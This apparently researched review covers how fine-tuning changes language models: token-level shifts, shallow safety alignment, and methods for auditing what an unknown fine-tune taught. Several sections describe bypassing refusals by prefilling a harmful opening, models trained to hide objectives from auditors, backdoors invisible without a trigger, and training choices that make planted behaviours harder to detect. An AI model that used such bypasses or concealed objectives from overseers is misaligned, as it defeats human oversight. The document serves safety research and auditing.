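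Most of the words that shifted concern style or refusal. "Thank", "Here" and "However" often shifted, as did "cannot", "sorry" and the beginning of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Words that carry knowledge mostly did not shift. In one example, the correct answer was "Chihuahua", and the base model's top choices included the name and most of the facts about the dog's weight and length.

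The shifts also shrank as the answer went on. The KL divergence between the models fell, and the base model's probability for the chat model's token rose until it was close to 1 near the end. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's token had an average rank better than fifth among the base model's predictions.

### The argument that alignment is superficial

Lin and colleagues took these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023 after training a good assistant on only 1,000 examples. Alignment here means the training that turns a pretrained model into a helpful and harmless assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If alignment had taught much new knowledge, the two models should disagree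 about content words. They disagree mostly about words like "However", so the base model probably had the knowledge already.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea by trying to get the same behaviour without fine-tuning. They gave base models a prompt with general instructions and three sample answers in the style of an assistant. With this prompt, Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b matched or surpassed their chat versions in an evaluation on 1,000 requests. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the token counts, because the base models had to write the answers themselves.

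The token counts are weak evidence partly because much of any text is easy to predict, so even very different models agree on most of it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 1.5-billion-parameter pretrained model. The large model wrote solutions to mathematics and science problems, and the small one predicted each next token in them. Well into the solutions, the two models had the same first choice at about 70% of positions, not far below the 77.7% for Llama-2, but this doesn't show that the small model can solve the same problems.

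A more serious objection is that the chat model chose how the answer began, so the base model never had to. This is in addition to the usual advantage a model has on its own text. At each later position, the comparison shows only what the base model would write next given the chat model's answer up to that point.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the base model gives each of seven shifted tokens a probability of 0.05. Even if it gave each of the other 93 a probability of 1, it would produce this answer less than once in a billion attempts. The two models can therefore agree at most positions even when the base model would almost never produce the whole answer. Lin and colleagues describe the same effect when they report that the base model could answer fluently once it was given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

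*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measures how much the opening of an answer affects accuracy. When the researchers made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%. "Okay" has this effect because of the text that followed it in the training data. After the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of that data, "Chicken" also became an effective opening. They also found that reinforcement learning makes such openings more likely.

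This result shows that a single word can change the rest of a base model's answer, so a large share of unshifted positions is weak evidence that training did little. But the result also supports part of the hypothesis, because Olmo-3-7B could already solve many of the problems and needed only the right start. "Superficial" can mean that training changes few positions or that it adds little ability, and training that changes few positions may still add a lot of ability.

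*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise. It measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task with the help of a given model. Good performance could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes with a pretrained model, but less than a kilobyte was enough after further training. On this account, the ability comes from pretraining, and later training makes it much easier to use.

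The hypothesis seems to hold better for safety and style than for reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of alignment it classes as superficial and adds it to base models. This made them safe, but they still did worse than the fully aligned models in mathematics and truthfulness. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that a model's format and style stop improving after about 100 examples, while its reasoning keeps improving with more data.

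Shifts don't keep fading over the course of a reasoning model's answer either. When Li and colleagues compared their large reasoning model with small models without reasoning training, the share of mismatches fell to about 0.2 and then climbed back to about 0.3. Most mismatches came at the start of a sentence, with words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Size alone cannot explain the pattern, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the large one far more often. The large reasoning model apparently keeps producing words that the other models would not, however much of its answer they are given.

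### Safety training that changes mainly the opening

Safety training gives the clearest case of a change at the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards to generate answers to 330 harmful requests. They then ran these answers through both the safety-trained chat version and the base version of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Neither model in a pair had generated the text.

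In both pairs, the KL divergence of the chat model from its base was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The safety-trained model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's at the start of an answer, but when given the beginning of a harmful answer, it predicted the rest much as the base model did.

This pattern suggests that anyone who bypasses a chat model's usual opening can get a harmful answer, and Qi and colleagues confirmed it. They gave the chat models the first few tokens of a harmful answer to continue. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. The comparison revealed a weakness that an ordinary test would have missed, because the chat models almost always refuse when they generate their own opening.

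Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting the base models' answers with a refusal.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A few words therefore account for most of the difference in harmful responses. But the researchers supplied the refusal only for requests they already knew were harmful. Given the same opening words, a base model would probably refuse a request for a soup recipe just as readily. The chat model has to determine from the request whether to refuse, and the result appears in the first few tokens, so where a change appears doesn't show how much the model had to learn to make it.

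Ordinary training does little to change a model's predictions for later tokens. Supervised fine-tuning contains no examples that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, because people don't write sample answers that way. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful beginning, so it receives no penalty for how it would continue one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also explains mathematically that later tokens contribute little to the training signal because the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well once it has begun.

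Later work shows that this results from particular training methods, not from safety training in general. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. This increased the divergence from the base model deeper in harmful answers and often made the model more resistant to attacks. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, extended the effect beyond the first few tokens by training on easy examples before hard ones. Across three model families, five kinds of attack succeeded an average of 16.5 percentage points less often than after standard preference training.

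Models that reason about a request before answering show different patterns. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a reasoning-based safety method, the KL divergence stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on harmful requests but very low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to help. This model's divergence from an unaligned model that used the same format was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Both models differed sharply from the base model from the first token, because the base model starts answering at once. An auditor who compared the safety-trained model only with the base model would have mistaken the new format for an effect of safety training.

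A model may also detect harm deep in a text even where its output differs little from the base model's. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the internal activity of chat models partway through harmful answers by inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The activity at this marker distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer got longer. The models were detecting the harm without acting on it, and comparing next-token probabilities on the harmful answer alone would not reveal this.

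### Which positions does reinforcement learning change?

*Sparse but Critical*, from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in more detail. It compares the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained using different forms of this method, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL keeps the model fairly close to its starting point. DAPO has no penalty for moving away from that point and lets a single update raise an unlikely token's probability further.

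The trained models generated 32 solutions to each problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The researchers then ran both the base model and the trained model on these solutions and calculated the JS divergence between the two models' predictions at every position. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

The method could exaggerate these shares because Meng and colleagues kept just enough of each model's most likely tokens to reach a total probability of 0.7. If both models give "the" a probability above 0.7, only "the" remains in each list, and the measured divergence is zero even if training raised its probability from 0.75 to 0.99. But when they repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions, the great majority of positions still showed almost no change.

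Using text from the trained models doesn't seem to explain the result either. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used solutions written by the base models instead. In four pairs of models, the two models' first choices differed at only about 1 to 4% of positions. Most were positions where the base model was uncertain, with an entropy about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

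Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. Meng and colleagues trained the same base model on 42,000 solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The divergence was higher throughout the answer, and more of the promoted tokens had been unlikely before training. As in *The Imitation Game*, part of the difference may arise because the model had to adopt another model's wording.

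After reinforcement learning, the average divergence was highest at the start of an answer, lower in the middle and slightly higher at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Individual answers varied widely, with large changes scattered throughout, so an auditor who checked only the openings would miss many of them.

Divergence can be high at one occurrence of a word and zero at another. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with high divergence, yet the divergence was low at most of its occurrences. In a hypothetical set of solutions, "the" might appear 1,000 times with high divergence at 30 of them, and "suppose" 20 times with high divergence at 15. "The" would then account for twice as many high-divergence positions, although only 3% of its occurrences had high divergence, compared with 75% for "suppose". But averaging over all occurrences of "the" would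 hide those 30 positions, which may matter because the alternative to "the" there would take the solution in another direction.

Even where the divergence was high, training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already considered plausible. At about 30% of these positions, the two models had the same first choice, though with a different probability. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices had a probability below 0.01 under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare cases may still be important, since DAPO, the stronger model, had more of them.

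*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons of base and trained models for measuring the size of such changes but largely ignoring their direction, which the log ratio would show.

### Swapping tokens between the models

A list of changed positions does not show which changes, if any, made the model better at mathematics. To find out, Meng and colleagues had the base model write a solution and replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's.

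1. Both models read the problem and the solution so far, and the software calculates the JS divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence is above a threshold, the software draws the next token from the trained model. Otherwise it draws the token from the base model.
3. It adds the token to the text that both models read, and returns to step 1.
4. After a set number of swaps, the base model writes the rest of the solution alone.

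The researchers repeated this with more and more swaps and recorded the accuracy each time. They also ran the reverse experiment, in which the trained model wrote the solution and the base model supplied tokens where the divergence was high. The table includes only swaps that changed the token. For example, with SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the trained model supplied about 75 tokens per solution, but only about 38 differed from what the base model would have written.

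| Problems | Main writer | Tokens from | Changed tokens per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% → over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% → over 14% |
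| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 | 6.5% | 5% → over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 | 9.9% | 32% → under 4.5% |

With SimpleRL, swapping 38 of the trained model's tokens into each solution raised the base model to the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024, and swapping 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed the whole gain. DAPO required more swaps because it had improved the model more and its solutions were longer. Accuracy rose or fell gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive on average. Swapping in DAPO's tokens at random positions instead improved accuracy much more slowly.

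A few changed tokens can have a large effect because a solution depends on many choices. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains 40 points where the model can go wrong, and any one mistake spoils the answer. If the base model chooses correctly 94% of the time at each point, it solves the problem 0.94^40 of the time, or about 8%. If training raises the 94% to 96.6%, the success rate rises to about 25%. The two models would differ at only 40 of the 1,000 positions, and only slightly at each.

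The average divergence over a text is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changed a model's performance. A backdoor is the most extreme case, since it may not change the model's predictions on a text that lacks its trigger.

### What swapping proves about cause

Swapping tokens gives stronger evidence than a correlation between changed positions and better answers, because it is an intervention. Researchers replaced the base model's tokens at selected positions with the trained model's, let the base model write the rest, and found that accuracy rose. The trained model's choices at those positions, combined with the base model's abilities, were therefore enough to produce most or all of the gain.

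But part of the result was certain in advance. If the threshold were zero, the software would take every token from the trained model wherever the two differed at all, so the combined model would be identical to the trained one. Meng and colleagues derive a limit for higher thresholds. If the software swaps wherever the KL divergence of base from trained exceeds the threshold, then:

KL of combined model from trained model ≤ threshold × expected number of positions without a swap

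They prove a similar limit for a variant of JS divergence. With a threshold of 0.03 and 950 positions without a swap, the limit is 28.5 nats, which is too high to guarantee anything. But most of these positions have a divergence far below the threshold. If the average were 0.00001, the total would be 0.0095 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the two models' accuracies could differ by at most 7 percentage points. It is therefore no surprise that enough swaps recover the gain, and the finding is that such a small number is enough.

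Akgül and colleagues had the base model always pick its most likely token, and substituted the trained model's first choice wherever the two differed. They report that this "reproduces the teacher's pass@1 exactly", where the teacher is the trained model and pass@1 is its average accuracy on a single attempt. That result was certain in advance, because the procedure generates the trained model's own solution word for word. Their control is more informative. When they used random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens at the same positions, accuracy did not improve and often got worse.

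In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used further controls to test which property of the swapped tokens matters. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, again taking the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. At the other positions the base model sampled at random, so the result was not fixed in advance.

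| What the base model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| The opening "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then its own first choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's first choice wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% |
| For comparison: the trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model's tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77 to 109%). But opening with "Alright", as every solution in the swapping experiment did, recovered about a third by itself. When the base model opened this way and also stopped sampling at random at the points of disagreement, it recovered about half. Roughly 40% of the gain then depended on the particular tokens the trained model chose after the opening. These shares are approximate because the base model's accuracy varied between 8.2 and 10.3% from run to run. They also need not add up, since the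 effects of the opening and of later tokens may depend on each other.

The trained model used "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but a rule that made the base model write "Wait" at set points cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. A word can therefore become much more likely as a model improves without helping everywhere it appears. In successful solutions to problems the base model had always failed, about 75% of the swaps that changed the text were ordinary differences in wording. Many of these swaps may have had no effect, and the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered.

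A small number of swaps also doesn't prove that the base model already had the ability. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model the capital of a country that never appeared in the base model's training data. Swapping in the one token that names the city would correct the base model's answer, even though the model learned that fact during fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model processes all the text so far before it supplies a token, so a single token can reflect everything it has learned.

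In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a base model with 0.6 billion parameters write solutions, while a reasoning model with 8 billion supplied about 8% of the tokens. The combination recovered most of the large model's performance and outperformed the small model's own trained version. Although the paper does not set out to show this, a few tokens can pass on much of the benefit of abilities that the large model surely has and the small one lacks.

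The case for hidden ability is much stronger when the weaker model supplies the tokens. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had a small chat model supply about 10% of the words, wherever a large base model was unsure. With Gemma-2 models, the large base model averaged 12.4% over 11 tests and the small chat model 55.7%. Together they averaged 70.3%, close to the large chat model's 74.4%. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the two models scored 6.7% and 4.7% separately and 86.0% together. The small model could not have supplied this ability, so the large base model must have had most of it and needed help using it.

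Another check is whether the base model can solve the same problems when given many attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained model was almost twice as likely as its base to solve an AIME problem on a single attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, both models solved about 61% of the problems at least once. For this model, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made successful solutions more likely rather than making new problems solvable.

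Swapping reveals even less about what changed inside the network. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines internal activity related to arithmetic errors and concludes that reinforcement learning improved the output without reshaping that activity. This agrees with the idea that training mostly changes how the model chooses between existing options, but the paper covers only one kind of error.

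A swapping test requires more access than a comparison on a fixed text. The auditor must be able to have both models continue any text they are given, and must see enough of their next-token distributions to find where they disagree. The test also needs something to score, such as correct answers or harmful responses. An auditor who doesn't know what a model was trained to do won't know what to score, and must first use the changed tokens to work out what the training was for.

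## Can an auditor find out what an unknown fine-tune was for?

An auditor who doesn't know the aim of a fine-tune can't choose a reference text to suit it. But narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces even on unrelated text, and several methods use these traces to infer the aim. Researchers test these methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property, so they can check whether the auditor's guess is right.

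### Diff Mining

Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues developed, produces a list of the tokens that fine-tuning raised most consistently.

1. Both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, the software subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and records the 100 tokens with the largest increase.
3. It counts how many of the 30,000 records each token appears in.
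4. The 100 tokens with the highest counts form the final list.

In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, such as Llama 3's, the average token appears in 0.08% of the records, so a token that appears in 10% of them stands out. Kocher and colleagues also tried recording between 5 and 5,000 tokens per context. On the one small model they used for this test, any number from 100 up worked well.

The Diff Mining list can reveal something that reading the training data would not. One of the model organisms acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. "Cats" ranked first on its list, appearing in 11.7% of the records, and "kitten", "pet" and "furry" were also near the top.

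The method also works on at least one model that wasn't built as a test. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model, and its list begins with words such as "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". These words show how the model learned to write out its reasoning, but not whether it reasons better.

Other lists contain tokens related to the purpose of the fine-tune but don't reveal it. One model organism played a guessing game in which it gave clues to the secret word "smile" but never said it. Its list included "selfies", "photographers" and "photos", along with many tokens that begin with a dash. An auditor would probably have guessed that the training was about photography.

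### Finding 52 hidden biases

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a harder test, an auditing game in which researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly when they rate answers during reinforcement learning. Further training then taught it to hide these beliefs. Not every team found the objective, even after tens of hours of work.

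Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to an open replication of this model, based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. With ordinary web text, they found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. They found more of the biases with other reference texts.

| Reference text | Token | Share of records | What the model believes about reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
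| Web pages | chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| Web pages | atomic | 11.5% | They like to see an element's atomic number in brackets |
| Web pages | decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| Web pages | Hindi | 7.7% | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers |
| Multilingual text | color | 16.8% | They prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word |
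| Mathematics problems | odds | 14.5% | They prefer probabilities written as odds |

"AI" topped the list on web pages, appearing in 60.6% of the records, which fits the subject that all 52 biases share. Some clues ranked lower when the text changed, such as "Kotlin", which was fifth on web pages but 74th on mathematics problems.

Kocher and colleagues already had the 52 biases to compare with the list, which made the matches much easier to see. "Kotlin" and "Hindi" name the situation in which a bias applies but not what the model does there. "Chocolate" is a better clue, because the bias consists of adding chocolate. Frequency alone doesn't separate clues from noise. "Population", which relates to a bias about quoting the population of countries, appeared in 7.7% of the records, the same share as "for". To identify the biases from the list, an auditor would have to ask both models for recipes,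 Kotlin code and answers about countries, and look for a pattern in how the answers differ.

### Sorting the tokens into topics

A single list mixes everything the model learned. Kocher and colleagues separate it with non-negative matrix factorisation, which researchers also use to find topics in a collection of documents. They assume that tokens raised for the same reason tend to rise in the same contexts. The invented figures below are logit differences, with a zero wherever a token was not among the 100 that rose most.

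| Context | Cake | Bakery | Script | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel now serves | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The restaurant opened | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Click here to download | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two topics reproduce this table exactly. One consists of "Cake" with a weight of 2 and "Bakery" with a weight of 1, and it counts double in the first context and once in the second. The other consists of "Script" and "Code" with a weight of 1 each, and it counts three times in the third context. In general:

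logit difference of a token in a context ≈ Σ (strength of topic in the context) × (weight of the token in the topic)

The sum runs over all topics. No strength or weight can be negative, so topics can add to each other but not cancel out. Real data don't fit exactly, so the software looks for the values that minimize the squared error. The auditor has to choose the number of topics or try several.

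Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. When they used five topics, one contained "Cake", "culinary" and Chinese words for baking, and another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which came from the headings of the training documents. Fine-tuning did cause this effect, but it was not part of the aim. The factorisation separated the capitals from the rest, but an auditor can't tell from the topics alone which ones the developer intended.

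### Reading the change from internal activity

The Activation Difference Lens compares what happens inside the two models instead of their outputs, so the auditor needs their weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, start from the activation at a layer halfway through the network, which is the long list of numbers that represents the text at each position. Both models read 10,000 unrelated web texts, and the software calculates:

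difference at a position = average over all texts of (activation in fine-tuned model − activation in base model)

The researchers do this for the first five positions and use two methods to interpret the result. Patchscope inserts the difference into the model while the model reads a short prompt, and records which tokens it then predicts. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated requests. The steered cat model wrote about "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

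An AI agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to work out what 33 model organisms had learned. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad advice, six played the guessing game, and one was the cat model. Another AI model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. In the table, a "question" is one prompt sent to both the base model and the fine-tuned model.

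| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers and up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |
| Results of the lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Results of the lens and up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |

For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 required identifying only the general subject, such as baking. The grades therefore mean that the agent nearly always identified that subject but found the specific content in fewer than a third of cases.

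Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its loss by always favouring that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the base model. This raised the loss on the training documents in all three models they tried, so favouring the subject had been helping there. On ordinary web text, the replacement lowered the loss in two of the models, as expected if they had overfitted. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because almost any such replacement disrupted the model.

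### Amplifying the difference while the model writes

An auditor can also have the fine-tuned model write text while software exaggerates how it differs from its base. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Their method, also known as logit diff amplification, chooses each token from these scores:

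amplified logit = fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − base logit)

The auditor sets α, the strength of the amplification. After the softmax, the formula amounts to multiplying each probability by a power of the ratio between the models and then rescaling:

amplified probability ∝ p_fine-tuned × (p_fine-tuned / p_base)^α

In the judge example, where fine-tuning raised the probability of "motion" from 0.25 to 0.60, an α of 1 raises it to 0.86. The probability of "wish", which fine-tuning had cut from 0.10 to 0.02, drops to about 0.002. The effect compounds over many tokens, so even a small α can make a rare kind of answer much more common.

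Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. They then gave it an unrelated prompt, a request for help from someone fed up with their husband. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With an α of 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and its standard seems to have been loose, since one of the six published examples only suggests "building a friendship" with the husband before leaving.

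Amplification can also give an early warning. In one reinforcement learning run, the finished model complied with a request for a hurtful remark about once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the run, the model still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25. This took an α of 20, because the two models hardly differed yet. Later in training the models differ more, so the same α would make the text incoherent.

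Aranguri and McGrath warn that the method cannot measure how common a behaviour is, because it makes rare behaviours more frequent. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a related technique to estimate how often a model fails, by mixing its logits with those of a less safe variant. For Qwen 3 4B, they needed 30 times fewer samples than simple counting would have. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also includes amplification among the company's investigations of how the model changed during training.

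### Recovering what the training documents said

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use amplification to recover the content of the training data. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, scores each token as follows:

score = (1 + β) × log p_fine-tuned − β × log p_base

This equals log p_fine-tuned plus β times the log ratio, which is the earlier formula with β in place of α. To prevent nonsense, the method also excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the fine-tuned model. In the judge example, this would rule out "wish".

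The larger change is that Brzozowski and colleagues leave out the conversation markers and start from an empty text or a single word ("The", "In", "A" or "It"). The base model could continue these openings in many ways, so whatever the fine-tuning favoured can appear in the fine-tuned model's continuation. The auditor doesn't need any idea of the subject beforehand.

Researchers generated 50 texts from each of 20 models, made by training four base models on each of five sets of false facts separately. One AI model summarised the texts and a second graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the false facts. Contrastive Decoding Diffing averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42, partly because the grading favoured details. It usually identified the right subject, but that alone could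 earn no more than a 2.

How much of this success came from amplification depended on the model. For Gemma 3 1B, the fine-tuned model alone scored 3.71 when it started from the same openings, and amplification raised this to 4.31. For Qwen3 32B, amplification raised the score from 1.82 to 3.49. The safeguard partly caused the low starting score, since Qwen3 32B scored 3.13 without amplification or the safeguard. It scored highest, 4.36, with a β of 2 and no safeguard.

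The researchers also tested the method on models trained on published collections of reasoning questions. It recovered the type and format of the questions almost perfectly from models trained on a single collection whose answers contained no reasoning steps. For five other models, trained on answers with reasoning steps, the method would have shown an auditor which questions were used, but in three cases it did not reveal that the answers included reasoning steps.

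### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

The texts that Brzozowski and colleagues generated kept mentioning an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking researcher in the texts about cakes, the chair of a government committee in those about drug approval, and an archaeological chemist in those about Roman concrete. The researchers found her name in the training documents. A Claude Sonnet model had written these and reused her for unrelated subjects.

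| Subject of the false facts | Training documents that name her | Generated texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| A vote on abortion in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The developers wanted to teach the models false facts about cakes or concrete, but the training documents also mentioned Rodriguez, so her name became more probable along with the false facts. The log ratio alone doesn't show which of these changes was intended. An auditor who had only the concrete model might conclude that someone had trained it to promote a scientist called Rodriguez. With all five models, the auditor would see the same name in five unrelated fields and suspect that it had got into the training documents by accident. A control fine-tune on other documents from the same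 generator could also reveal this.

How often a name comes up in a model's texts is not a reliable measure of how often it appeared in the training data. Rodriguez appeared in about half of the texts from the cake models but in only 1 training document in 200.

Diff Mining lists contain accidents of the same kind, such as the capital letters from document headings. When developers mixed web text into the training of the cake models, Kocher and colleagues often found pornographic words among the raised tokens. They suggest that the web text contained such language, or that training on it undid an earlier suppression of these words. An auditor who didn't know about the web text could easily misjudge what the developer was trying to do.

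Accidental features of the training data can still help an auditor who recognises them as accidental. Six of the 20 AI-written summaries in the study by Brzozowski and colleagues included an unprompted conclusion that the training data were synthetic or fabricated, for example because one author appeared in incompatible fields. This is useful evidence of where the data came from, even though it is not the aim of the training.

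### Why broader training is harder to read

Most of these results come from models trained on a single subject, while companies usually fine-tune assistants on many tasks at once. Using the Activation Difference Lens, Minder and colleagues found partial traces in models adapted to a somewhat broader domain, and minimal or no readable traces of ordinary chat training.

Narrow training can mask the effects of chat training. In one test, the researchers compared models trained on false facts with the raw pretrained network, so the difference included all of the chat training. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as it did with the correct base model. The method is therefore robust to a wrong choice of base, but the result also shows how unusual the test models are.

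Minder and colleagues then made the training less narrow by adding varying amounts of web text to 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade was no longer above 2 in any setting. But some models, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain why the traces weakened.

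Diff Mining held up better in a similar test. Kocher and colleagues used cake models based on Qwen3 1.7B, trained with up to two web texts for every synthetic document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent with the token list reached better conclusions. This is probably because Diff Mining can detect small increases in the probability of unlikely words, whereas the lens needs a strong average signal. The test covered only one subject and one small base model, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on ordinary chat training.

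### When the same behaviour comes from different training

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate how strongly a model shows a behaviour from how easily an auditor can detect it. The researchers built 61 model organisms from two small base models. The models stated false facts about cakes, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines in any military context. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the behaviours with four methods that use the models' internal activity.

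Auditing success varied widely between models that behaved alike, and the ranking of the training methods changed between behaviours. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the trained behaviour. One of the four auditing methods uses an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed training, mixing clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the results of Minder and colleagues, possibly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant, while in the earlier experiments the models trained on mixed data had sometimes learned less.

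Two more realistic ways of building the models had clearer effects. In the first, the researchers worked the Italian food or the submarines into OLMo's original preference training instead of adding them to a finished assistant, and the resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. In the second, the researchers trained clean models on answers written by the model organisms. The oracle identified the behaviour in these copies 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% in models that had learned it directly.

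Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a copy learns the behaviour without the unnatural style of the original training data. If they are right, methods that do well on ordinary model organisms may do so partly because of accidental details like the name Rodriguez. But none of the four methods works on output probabilities alone, so the results don't show how much worse Diff Mining or amplification would do on such a copy.

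Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in unrelated ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that such a model may be less coherent and less capable than anything a company would release. This damage may also make the behaviour harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activations into tokens, on 19 models from the Lottery collection. The lens was better at revealing the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). With so few models, this doesn't prove that the damage itself hid the behaviour.

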